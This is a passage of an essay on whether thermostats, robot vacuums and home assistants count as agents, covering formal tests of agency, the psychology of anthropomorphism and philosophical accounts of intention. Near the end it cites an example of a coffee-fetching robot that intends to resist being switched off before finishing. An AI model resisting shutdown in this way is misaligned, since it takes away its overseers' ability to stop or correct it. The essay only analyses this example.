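| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Mechanism | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Mechanism | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Mechanism | 12 to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Goal | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Goal | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |

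According to Orseau and colleagues, a simple rule about turning right explains the triangle's path better than a desire to avoid walls does. The same would apply to a robot vacuum that merely follows the skirting board.

The result also depends on which descriptions the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The mechanical descriptions did better when the goal descriptions allowed only one goal for the whole path, but the goal descriptions did much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal.

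How the descriptions are weighed matters at least as much. An engineer could write a program that finds the best way to reach any goal, and then give it the goal of covering the floor. That counts as a mechanical description, and it is longer than the goal only by the length of the program. If the program took 15 bits, a goal that fitted equally well could never be favoured over the mechanical description by more than 2¹⁵, or 32,768, to 1, however complicated the behaviour.

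Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. But this penalty would not count the time spent planning how to reach a goal, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest correcting this by counting each bit of a goal twice. In the vacuum example, the 30 bits would become 60. If nothing else changed, the odds would go from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the goal description to about a million to 1 against it. They accept that the probability is subjective, and they did not test whether it matches human judgements.

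### Two objections from Kenton and colleagues

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this method and look instead at whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. One objection is that the method cannot work where very few behaviours are possible. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, a direct description of that choice is so short that naming a goal does not shorten it. The fixed thermostat, which only turns a switch on or off, is close to this case. Its borderline result may therefore reflect how little it can do, rather than a nature halfway between agent and mechanism.

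Their other objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake an accident for agency. Their example of a rock in a pipe is not the most convincing, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short a description as "it wants to stop the water". A vacuum that plays back a long list of random turns would be harder for the method to classify. If the list happened to cover one particular flat perfectly, "it wants to cover the floor" would be much shorter than the list, and the run alone would not reveal the accident, though moving a chair would. Orseau and colleagues could include runs with the chair moved in their evidence, so the objection is strongest against a verdict based on a few runs in unchanging conditions.

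### A goal for every behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) tests whether a system's behaviour is the best possible for some goal in some imagined environment, assuming the observer already knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The environment sends the system sensor readings and also produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to detect. If the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success, the observer can consistently treat it *as if* it believed it was in that environment and wanted that success. The paper leaves open whether true agency requires anything more.

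*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every system can be interpreted as an agent with beliefs and a goal in at least one way, though the interpretation may be trivial. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is always an imagined environment in which that behaviour is the only optimal one, such as an environment where any departure from it permanently destroys the system's chance of success. For example, a timer that runs the boiler for twenty minutes in every hour is ideally rational if it is interpreted as believing that a twenty-first minute would destroy its chance of success.

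McGregor and colleagues describe this as a sort of "no-go theorem" and a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, because behaviour that is optimal for some goal has no special features that identify an agent. The theorem does not refute the method, since Orseau and colleagues also accept that every system has a goal description. Describing the timer's goal takes about as long as describing its mechanism, because the imaginary disaster has to include the timer's whole schedule. But the theorem means that the method must rely mostly on its preference for short descriptions, which is the part that depends most on the observer.

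Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate on this approach. In a household version of one of their examples, a home assistant has to get a message to a resident at least once. It sends the message to her phone, which is on 90% of the time, and receives no confirmation. It then tries the bedroom speaker, as though it believed that the phone was off. The phone is probably on, but in that case the message has already arrived and the second attempt makes no difference, so the assistant only needs to plan for the case in which the first attempt failed. Someone who inferred its beliefs from its behaviour without knowing its goal would get them wrong.

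McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which beliefs and goals an observer can consistently ascribe, but not which are worth ascribing. They suspect the answer is related to limits on memory and computation. The framework also does not account for the form beliefs take. A person can believe there are seven biscuits in a jar without having considered that the number squared is 49, but in the framework these are the same belief.

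### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a more general conclusion. They argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices that the system does not settle, which together they call a reference frame. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, divide them into four, and argue that each one depends on such a choice:

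1. *Boundary.* An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, but there is usually more than one sensible place to draw the line. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world depending on the activity.
2. *Source of action.* An agent must originate what it does. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. Causal methods for finding the source, including the one that Kenton and colleagues use, depend on which variables the investigator puts in the model. In some cases, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not.
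3. *Goal.* An agent must have a goal, but an observer can find one for any system that has outputs. A broken thermostat that always gives the command for 20 °C could have the goal of giving that command, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling such goals out as meaningless takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.
4. *Adaptivity.* An agent must adjust its behaviour in pursuit of its goal. A fixed rule that turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm is adaptive if any change of output counts. It is not adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

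This definition of agency requires all four properties, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency also depends on the frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

The second premise is only that verdicts differ between frames in some cases, and the fourth is only that they differ for many systems. A person would probably count as an agent in any frame that anyone seriously proposed. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but it is not arbitrary merely because the system does not determine it. A tailor's customer does not determine whether the tailor measures in inches or centimetres, but either is better than measuring by eye.

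Whether a learning thermostat counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. For example, one of Google's servers might work out the schedule and send it to the unit on the wall.

| Boundary around | The resident turns the dial | The schedule changes | The heater starts to cool the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit on the wall | An input from outside | Because of a command from outside | The unit goes on calling for heat |
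| The unit and the server | An input from outside | Because of a calculation inside | It goes on calling for heat, unless Google has programmed a check |
| The unit, the server and the resident | An event inside | Because of the resident's choices and the server's calculation, both inside | The resident changes a setting or calls an engineer |

The same equipment learns in the second row but not in the first, and in the third it can also cope with a reversed heater. The rows describe the same unchanged house with different boundaries, and once someone chooses a boundary, anyone can check whether the entries in that row are correct. Speed also depends on the frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track.

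Some boundaries are more informative than others. A system that includes the resident can handle a reversed heater, but only because she could already do so. The unit and the server together make a better candidate, because neither can learn the household's habits alone. The server has no sensors or dial, and the unit does not calculate.

The comparison with speed is less helpful for the third premise. Physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, but Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting between views of what makes a goal meaningful. Two people who disagree about that therefore still disagree about agency. Abel and colleagues admit it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that Dennett's idea could become one, by choosing the frame that predicts or explains best.

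### A minimum score

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026), a theoretical paper that reports no experiments, proposes a much more specific test. Ferreira works for Wyrde AI and is mainly interested in personal assistants that decide for themselves when to step in. He holds that an agent needs five elements: a lasting intention, perception of its situation, an appraisal of how much that situation matters, a choice among permitted behaviours, and feedback that revises how it behaves. Each element scores 1 if fully present, ½ if partly present and 0 if absent. A system that scores 0 on any element does not count as an agent.

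The thermostat scores 0 for appraisal. To earn even a ½ for this element, a system must draw on more than its present input, such as memory or predicted consequences, and must weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed test. A thermostat stores a set point but only compares the temperature with it. It gets partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, but outcomes don't change how it behaves next time. It averages 22% on a longer list of nine elements. Ferreira calls it a "delegated system", meaning that a person has given it a task and can take that task away, but the thermostat is not an agent.

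Ferreira gives a chatbot with no lasting memory an average score of 33% and classes it with the thermostat. A chat assistant that remembers earlier conversations and can use tools averages 39% and counts as an agent. The two differ only in their score for appraisal, so that score, not the average, explains why only one is an agent. A home assistant could therefore become an agent by his standard if its makers add a memory that affects what it flags or postpones.

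Ferreira does not score vacuums, but one that has learned the value of docking would probably score higher than one that docks whenever its battery falls below 15%. The learning vacuum compares the consequences it expects from its record of earlier runs, whereas the other follows a fixed rule, as a thermostat does. Ferreira counts a game-playing program trained by reinforcement learning as an agent, which supports this reading.

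Ferreira's standard is hard to apply in some cases. A thermostat that ran the boiler harder as the room got colder would respond by degrees, but it is unclear whether it would be weighing how much the cold matters. He recognises that a borderline score can decide how a system is classified, and he leaves open how reliable the scoring is. It is also unclear why appraisal should be part of the minimum. Appraisal is plainly important for an assistant that has to decide whether to interrupt someone, but a system could pursue a goal well without judging how much each situation matters. Ferreira's requirement may therefore describe a good assistant better than it describes the minimum for an agent.

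### Convenient description or real pattern?

Ferreira examines how a system works, whereas Dennett's approach relies on successful prediction. Dennett at first presented this as a practical matter. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes him as writing that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not they "really" have beliefs, because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict them. Stich notes that *any* object would then qualify if people could usefully predict it by assuming that it behaves rationally. Dennett later made the stronger claim that a system this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. That would make "the vacuum wants to recharge" true if describing the vacuum this way predicts its behavior well enough, whereas on the earlier view the sentence might be only a convenient description.

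Critics object that prediction can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose someone secretly steers a robot vacuum by remote control. An observer taking the intentional stance would predict its movements very well, but the beliefs and desires behind them would be the operator's. Dennett could reply that the observer had correctly identified an intentional system but drawn its boundary too narrowly. This is a fair answer, but it relies on knowing what caused the movements, which watching the robot would not reveal. Searle's objection to as-if talk goes further, since he would deny that a robot vacuum has desires even when nobody is steering it.

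Dennett answers the charge that the intentional stance is merely convenient by arguing that it picks out patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them. He imagined Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone and have no notion of belief or desire. A person who hears someone promise on the telephone to be home for dinner correctly predicts that a car will arrive. The Martians can predict the same arrival only by calculating every turn of the wheel, so the person's success seems miraculous to them. Dennett writes that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", absorbing physical variations that might as well be random, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*.

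The vacuum's return to its dock is a modest pattern of the same kind. The robot still ends up on the dock if a child kicks it sideways, a wheel slips on the rug, or someone leaves a basket in the doorway. A Martian who calculated each run separately would predict all of them correctly but miss what they had in common. An owner who says that the robot wants to recharge has noticed something true about how it would behave in other situations, including ones that never occur.

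In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett says that a pattern is real if the data containing it can be described more briefly than by listing every detail. The description may still be useful if it gets some details wrong. Orseau and colleagues measure something close to this. Dennett's definition also makes the existence of a pattern less a matter of taste than the word "stance" suggests, because nobody can describe a truly random list more briefly just by choosing to.

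Dennett accepted that two different ascriptions of belief and desire might sometimes fit a system's behaviour equally well, and that no deeper fact would then decide between them. For example, "it wants to be on the dock" and "it wants its sensor to read *docked*" predict the same movements by a robot vacuum until someone tricks the sensor. Tricking the sensor could separate these two descriptions, but McGregor and colleagues' theorem suggests that stranger alternatives would remain. A realist about mental states will find it hard to accept that no deeper fact decides between such descriptions of a person. This is easier to accept for a vacuum, since an engineer who knows everything about its program might agree that neither description of its goal is the correct one.

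Even so, a pattern can be real without being a pattern of *action*. Water flowing down a valley reaches the sea whatever boulders lie in its way, and nobody needs to mention a goal to explain why. The vacuum is different because citing a goal predicts its route more briefly than listing its movements. Someone who agrees with Dretske or Davidson that actions need causes of a particular kind can accept this and treat the pattern as evidence of such causes. That evidence is often the best available for a person, because nobody can read a brain in enough detail, but an engineer can check for the causes of a vacuum's movements directly by reading its program.

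Dennett's reply gives a stronger reason to count the vacuum as an agent than the thermostat. Explaining how the vacuum gets home from every room would take much longer without referring to its goal. For the fixed thermostat, the rule about switching at 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C is already as short as a statement of its goal and predicts more exactly when the heating will come on.

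## Why people say that devices want and decide

People say without thinking that a vacuum wants to recharge, and hardly anyone first compares the length of that description with the length of another. They say such things even about thermostats that don't learn. Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for this habit of attributing human characteristics, motives or feelings to other things, and they have studied what prompts it.

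### Moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that someone had moved a short distance between exposures.

The experimenters asked 34 of the women simply to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and she once called the large triangle "he". The others described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room until she can escape.

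A second group of 36 was told to treat the movements as the actions of persons, so their answers show how far viewers agree about motives but not whether they would attribute motives unprompted. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc entered the house out of fear or to get away from the fight. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him. The shapes and their paths were the same, so the order of the movements must have caused the difference.

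Small changes in motion can make an object seem to want something. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two displays that look almost identical. In one, a red circle hits a green circle and sets it moving. In the other, the green circle moves off just before the red one arrives, and the red circle seems to want to catch it. A robot vacuum that stops short of a chair leg may likewise look more alive than one that bumps into the leg and turns, even if the only difference is a sensor that works at a distance.

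### Unpredictable gadgets and lonely owners

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three psychological factors determine when people anthropomorphize:

- *Elicited agent knowledge* is what people already know about human beings, which they apply to other things when it comes to mind easily and seems to fit.
- *Effectance motivation* is the wish to explain and understand what other things do. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* describes it as a desire for control, predictability and understanding.
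- *Sociality motivation* is the desire for company.

When a robot vacuum turns back from the bedroom, its owner wants to know why, and she knows what she would be thinking if she turned back from a door. If she lives alone, she may also like the idea of having somebody else in the flat.

Experiments support the second factor. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies in which people anthropomorphized a thing more when it seemed less predictable or when they had a stronger incentive to understand it. This fits awkwardly with Dennett's defence of the intentional stance, which rests on successful prediction. A thermostat with a loose contact that lights the boiler at odd hours would probably seem to its owner to have more of a mind of its own than a working one. But it would be worse at keeping the room at any temperature, so ascribing a desire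 for warmth to it would be less useful for predicting its behaviour. Dennett could reply that people try the intentional stance when simpler ways of predicting have failed, and that it sometimes works. That may be true, but feeling the need for an explanation is not evidence that this one is right.

The evidence about loneliness is weaker than its fame suggests. *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) reported three studies of how people saw gadgets, pets and religious agents such as God. People who were chronically lonely, or whom the experimenters had made to feel lonely, anthropomorphized more or believed more strongly in religious agents. The third study suggested that bad moods in general did not have this effect.

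*Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* later found the same association among 178 people. According to Vice's *Lonely People Are More Likely to See Objects as Humanlike*, some participants first thought about an important relationship and others about an acquaintance. They then read descriptions of four devices, including Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away to make its owner get up. They rated each device on social qualities, such as "having a mind of its own", and on others, such as efficiency. Thinking about an important relationship made participants anthropomorphize less.

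However, the largest of these studies, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 885 Americans online and found little or no support for the link. People did anthropomorphize gadgets more when they thought the gadgets were harder to control, which fits the idea of effectance.

This replication is also limited, because it tested only the correlation with chronic loneliness and did not try to make anyone feel lonely, though Chambers (2024) notes in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* that later attempts to do so had produced mixed results. A reviewer worried that participants' anthropomorphism scores were low, which could make a correlation hard to detect. The replicators accept in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter #750* that reusing the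 gadgets from 2008 might have contributed to the result, but add that critics could have objected just as easily to new ones. On balance, loneliness probably explains little of why people in general say that gadgets have minds.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites the 2008 studies when it links anthropomorphism of AI to loneliness. It also notes that people have given loneliness as a reason for seeking out companion chatbots. But wanting company can lead someone to talk to a chatbot whether or not she believes it has intentions.

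### Vacuums, thermostats and smart speakers

DailyGood's *Seeing Human* (2008) repeats a claim that 70% of Roomba owners name their device. Even if the figure is right, people also name boats, so a name is little evidence of what an owner believes.

Yang and Rebaudengo's *When Objects Talk Back* describes a study in which users of the Nest thermostat did not fully understand what "learning" meant, because the device seemed only to repeat what they had set. Some also distrusted it, and one complaint was that the Nest "is doing its own [thing] and doesn't tell you what it is doing". The first reaction makes the thermostat seem a mere recorder and the second makes it seem wilful, but both are understandable if people could not see why it changed the temperature. In that case, people said it was doing its own thing as much because it explained so little to them as because of how it worked.

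*Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment* (Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal, 2023) has the best record of everyday talk, taken from eight households with new smart speakers. About 106 minutes of video show people setting up the speakers. A recorder also saved the three minutes before and after anyone spoke the wake word. It ran for several weeks at first and again a few months later, and collected about 18 hours of audio.

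At a birthday dinner, Jan-Ole asked Alexa to tell a joke to Jürgen, his girlfriend's father. When noise from the kitchen drowned it out, he protested that Alexa was telling a joke, as though the others were interrupting a guest. Habscheid and colleagues suggest that he was trying to impress or entertain Jürgen. In another home, three brothers bluntly rejected a suggestion from the speaker, and their sister Josie said "oh poor one". Lukas was delighted when his speaker recognised which of two flatmates was talking. Soon afterwards, he asked it for the number of covid cases in Münster, and when it gave him information about postcodes, he told his flatmate, "Alexa is unable to cope."

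Habscheid and colleagues conclude that people grant agency to a speaker and withdraw it from one moment to the next. They treat agency as something that people and devices establish during an exchange, so they do not ask whether Lukas was right either time. His change of mood fits their conclusion better than his words do. "Unable to cope" is something people say about an overworked colleague, so he kept the vocabulary of agency while denying that the speaker was any good. Jan-Ole did much the same when Alexa could not find his girlfriend Damaris among his contacts. He still called Alexa "she", asking "why can't she do that" while he looked through the contacts in the app for a wrong setting.

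### Asking people to reason about computers

If people really thought devices had minds like theirs, they should expect a device to reason and behave as a person would. Levin, Saylor and colleagues tested this with two experiments in *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*.

In the first study, 23 students read about invented properties of a man called John or of a Dell computer, and judged whether other things shared them. Some properties involved understanding what people want or believe. For example, John's brain might use an "M-rule" to predict what someone will do next from that person's preferences. Others involved only storing or processing information, such as grouping memories by when the events occurred. The table gives the share of John's properties that students attributed to each of the other things.

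| Target | Properties that involve understanding people | Properties that involve only information |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 39% | 64% |
| Robot | 39% | 45% |
| Mouse | 52% | 52% |
| Thermostat | 20% | 9% |

Students were fairly willing to believe that a computer stores information as John does, but much less willing to believe that it understands people as he does. They seldom attributed either kind of property to the thermostat. Only the difference for the computer was statistically significant. These questions concern understanding other people's minds, though, and something could have a goal without that ability, as a dog can want its dinner whether or not it understands its owner's preferences.

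The second experiment deals more directly with goals. A person, a robot or a computer reaches twice for one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. Someone who thinks the reaching had a goal should expect the next reach to follow the object, while someone who thinks it was merely mechanical should expect the next reach to go to the old place. Across six problems of this general kind, participants gave the goal-directed answer 59% of the time for the person, 45% for the robot and 38% for the computer. The difference between the person and the computer was significant, but the robot did not differ reliably from either.

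This is useful evidence that adults distinguish people from computers when they have to make a prediction, but it is not strong. Only 33 people took part, divided among the three conditions. The experimenters also used intentional language for the person and the robot but more mechanical language for the computer, which may have produced some of the difference. The computer was a camera attached to a lifting device, and people might expect something different from a home assistant that answers them in sentences.

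### A ball that seems to want to play

Designers can deliberately make a device seem to have intentions. *Objects with Intent* (Rozendaal, Boon and Kaptelinin, 2019) uses its title as a name for familiar things designed to behave as though they had aims. One idea in the paper is a bedside lamp that "wants" its owner to sleep. It dims through the evening, and the later it gets, the harder the light is to turn back up.

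Rozendaal and colleagues' main example is Fizzy, a robotic ball meant to get children in hospital to move about. It wiggles to invite play, rolls away so that a child will follow, shakes when someone picks it up and vibrates when someone strokes it. They tried it in a children's cancer hospital with eight families, whose children were between three and six, in seven sessions that each included about half an hour of play. The ball could not do any of this on its own, so a researcher in the room secretly steered it with a joystick and three buttons.

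The families sometimes examined Fizzy as an object, sometimes used it in a game and sometimes treated it as a creature. Vanessa kicked it around the room almost at once. When Tina asked why it was shaking, her mother said it wanted to roll. David asked whether it moved by itself or by remote control. Later, when his father dropped Fizzy, David warned him that it was going to cry and sang it a lullaby.

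Adults, such as Tina's mother, supplied many of the intentions. People evidently saw some purpose in Fizzy's movements, but not always the one the designers had in mind. The designers meant the shaking to look like an attempt to get away, but some people took it for laughter. When Fizzy rolled away, which was meant as teasing, some thought it was leading them somewhere.

When Ed rolled the ball away, clapped and shouted "Fizzy come!", it came back because the researcher had heard him and decided to return it. The ball was a real-life version of the vacuum that someone secretly steers by remote control. Rozendaal and colleagues claim only that such objects can appear to have needs of their own.

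### What the habit proves

Saying that a device wants or decides something proves little about the device, and Heider and Simmel's first group gives a rough idea of how little. Of 34 people, 33 described pieces of cardboard as living things. If all 34 would have done so had the shapes really had goals, then hearing one such description should multiply the odds that a thing has goals by 34/33, an increase of about 3%. When an owner puts a basket in the doorway and her robot vacuum finds another way to its dock, the route it takes is much better evidence than her remark that it wants to get home.

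A psychological explanation of why people say that devices want and decide does not show whether those claims are true. People also rely on movement to judge what other people intend, which is what Heider and Simmel made their film to study. If a psychological cause were enough to discredit a judgment, it would discredit those judgments too.

Some of these causes also lead people to correct judgments more reliably than others. An owner's loneliness has no connection with her robot's program, so if she said the robot wanted something only because she was lonely, she would be right only by luck. Movement is a better guide, because things that pursue goals often go round obstacles and change course before a collision. But it misleads people when something else produces the same movements, as the hidden researcher did for Fizzy.

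It is also uncertain how many of these descriptions express beliefs. Heider and Simmel knew that their triangles were cardboard, but still wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the other. They explained that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and hard to understand. Their questionnaire asked viewers what kind of person the large triangle was, but not whether they thought it was really angry. Rozendaal and colleagues quote the researcher Leila Takayama, who suggests that people respond to some objects as agents in the moment but would probably not regard them as agents on reflection.

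People who say that a device wants something might, if questioned, take back only part of what they implied. An owner who says that her vacuum wants to recharge would probably deny that it feels hungry or minds being stuck under the sofa. She might still insist that it was trying to reach the dock and would have gone through the kitchen if she had blocked the hall. That claim is about what the vacuum does and why, so she could be right about it even if she said "wants" only out of habit.

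## Intentions in people and in devices

An owner who insists that her robot vacuum was trying to reach its dock comes close to saying that it intended to get there. Suppose the vacuum, low on battery, steers round a sock that its camera has detected, knocks over a vase that its sensors missed, and carries on to the dock. A person who did the same on her way to an armchair would have intended to go round the sock and to sit down, but not to knock over the vase. Philosophers explain this difference in several ways, and their explanations have different implications for devices, even leaving aside whether intending requires awareness.

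### Reasons, plans and guidance

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe held that people act intentionally when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to what they do. Someone who steps round a sock can answer "So as not to slip." She also knows that she is stepping round it without watching herself do it. If a friend asks why she knocked over a vase, she may say that she didn't know she had, in which case the question does not apply.

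Neither the two thermostats nor the vacuum can answer the question. An engineer can read in the vacuum's log that it turned because its camera detected a sock, but she finds this out by observation, as she would find out why a pipe leaked. The devices' inability to answer does not settle whether they have intentions, however, because Anscombe allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention it cannot express.

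Another of her examples suits devices better. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list. The vacuum's map resembles the detective's list, since the robot corrects the map when it finds a door shut. Its instruction to dock resembles the shopper's list, since the robot moves when it is not on the dock. But a thermostat's set point also resembles the shopper's list, so an intention must involve more than this resemblance.

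On Davidson's account, if the robot turned because it wanted to dock and believed that something was in the way, it went round the sock intentionally and knocked over the vase unintentionally. But Davidson set a high standard for belief. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he doubted that a dog barking up an oak after a cat could believe anything about the tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need soil. Even if a vacuum has learned to respond to socks in the way Dretske required, nothing in it connects socks with feet or laundry, although the home assistant can make such connections whenever someone asks.

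Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that if agency requires acting with intent, and intent requires beliefs and desires, then most animals are not agents. They propose that an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. They deny that how a Mars rover explores is up to the rover, which is hard to reconcile with Spirit and Opportunity choosing routes on the spot. Their objection is a good reason not to make Davidson's standard the minimum for agency, but it does not count against his account of acting *for a reason*.

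Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treated intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to be in Leeds by noon has settled the matter and doesn't reconsider it without a reason. She has to find a way to get there, such as a train, and can't consistently plan to be in London at noon as well. These demands help to distinguish what people intend from what they merely expect. Bratman compared a bomber who aims to kill civilians with one who attacks a munitions factory knowing that civilians will die. Only the first has to work out how to kill them, rules out plans that would save them, and tries again if they survive.

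The vacuum treats the dock as the first bomber treats his target. It computes a route, tries another doorway if a basket blocks the first, and corrects its steering if it drifts back towards the sock. It makes no such adjustments to knock over the vase, and if the vase had wobbled and stayed upright, the robot would not have tried again. By these criteria, it intended the detour and the docking but not the vase's fall.

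It is less clear whether the vacuum is *committed* to docking. A person who sticks to a plan could have reconsidered it, whereas the vacuum keeps its destination until its program replaces it. The learning thermostat has even less of a plan. It has a timetable, and about the only means it can choose is to start heating early so that the house is warm by seven. The fixed thermostat only responds to the current temperature.

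Something that fails Bratman's test may still be able to act. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists planning as one of seven capacities that agents have to different degrees. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent, or that a robot vacuum that learns a map is one, as long as people remember how limited both are.

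The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set an even weaker requirement in "The Problem of Action" (1978), where he argued that acting is moving under one's own guidance. A spider acts when it walks, but not when a boy moves its legs in the same pattern with strings. Guidance does not require constant intervention, since a driver coasting downhill guides the car if he is ready to brake or steer. In this sense, the vacuum guided its detour but not the fall of the vase. Frankfurt kept the term "intentional action" for something more deliberate, so passing his test for acting does not show that a robot has an intention in Bratman's sense.

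Frankfurt also noticed that pupils widen when the light fades, a useful adjustment that some mechanism in the person guides, rather than the person herself. A thermostat is like the pupil without the person. It corrects the temperature, but it is hard to say what agent would be guiding it. The vacuum has a better claim to agency, because its map, camera and battery reading all help to determine its course. But that claim depends on what makes guidance the creature's own, which Frankfurt did not explain exactly.

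| Device | Anscombe: answers "Why?" | Davidson: acts for a reason | Bratman: has plans | Frankfurt: guides its movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat | Fails: it gives no answers | Fails: it has no network of beliefs | Fails: it deals only with the present | Doubtful: it adjusts as a pupil does |
| Learning thermostat | Fails: it gives no answers | Fails: it stores preferences but has no network of beliefs | Mostly fails: it has a timetable and hardly any choice of means | Doubtful, for the same reason as the fixed one |
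| Mapping vacuum | Fails, though so does a cat | Fails: it has too few beliefs, if any | Partly passes: it finds means, but its commitment is doubtful | Passes about as well as the spider |
| Home assistant | Gives answers, which may not be true | Passes the test of language, but its stated reason must also be the cause | States plans, which it may not keep | Depends on how it controls other machines |

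### Testing an intention with a guarantee

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention precisely enough to calculate with. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

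In the formal version, slightly simplified here, π is the policy that the agent follows and *U* is its utility, a number for how well things go by its own standard. The agent intentionally causes outcomes *O* in a situation *e* if three conditions hold:

1. *O* belongs to some set of outcomes *Y*, and *e* belongs to some set of situations *W*.
2. The agent could have followed another policy π′ for which

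   E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* guaranteed in *W*]

3. No smaller choice of *Y* or *W* would satisfy this inequality.

E is the average the agent expects, given its beliefs. Guaranteeing *Y* means fixing the outcomes in *Y* as they would have been under π. *Y* can be larger than *O* because one reason is not always enough to make an agent act. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, but keep her money if she would get only one of these benefits.

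To apply the definition to the vacuum, suppose that it earns 10 points for docking and loses 1 for taking a detour, so going round the sock earns 9. If it drives straight on, the sock jams its brush, and it never reaches the dock and earns nothing. The test is whether guaranteeing an outcome would make driving straight on worth at least 9 points.

| Outcome guaranteed | What happens if the robot drives straight on | Points | Intended? |
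|---|---|---|---|
| None | The sock jams the brush | 0 | – |
| The robot passes round the sock | Something pushes it round the sock, and it docks | 9 | Yes |
| The brush stays clear | It drives over the sock and docks | 10 | Yes |
| The vase falls | The vase falls and the sock jams the brush | 0 | No |
| The robot docks | It reaches the dock despite the sock | 10 | Yes |

Grouping the vase's fall with the docking does not make the fall intended. If both were guaranteed, driving straight on would be worth 10 points, but it would be worth the same if only the docking were guaranteed, so the third condition excludes the fall. The restriction to certain situations excludes lucky results. For example, if the owner was going to carry the robot to its dock that evening whatever the robot did, it did not intentionally cause its own docking.

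If the vase blocked the only gap leading to the dock, the robot would intend to knock it over, because it would have no need to push the vase if it were sure to fall anyway. Ward and colleagues make the same point about means with a robot that fetches coffee. If that robot succeeds, it intended to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tried to switch it off before it finished.

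A robot can foresee the vase's fall without intending it. Suppose the vase is on the robot's map and its engineers deduct 4 points for a breakage. Going round the sock still earns 5, while driving straight on with a guaranteed breakage would score −4. The robot expected the damage and went ahead, but did not intend it. Ward and colleagues deliberately define only this direct kind of intention. The law also recognises an indirect kind, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money cannot excuse the deaths by saying that he wanted only the money. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, "The vacuum didn't intend it" can describe either an accident or damage that the robot expected.

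All of this assumes that the vacuum has a utility and beliefs about what its actions cause, which a vacuum with ranked drives may not have. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, building on Kenton and colleagues' idea of an agent, in which a system intends an outcome if it would change its policy once that outcome was guaranteed. Suppose two vacuums each swerve around a sock and knock over a vase. Their owner could test whether they swerved to protect the brush by fitting a guard that stops anything from tangling it. A vacuum with a fixed rule about socks would keep swerving, which would show that it had not swerved for that reason. One that went on learning from its runs might eventually drive over the sock, which would show that it had.

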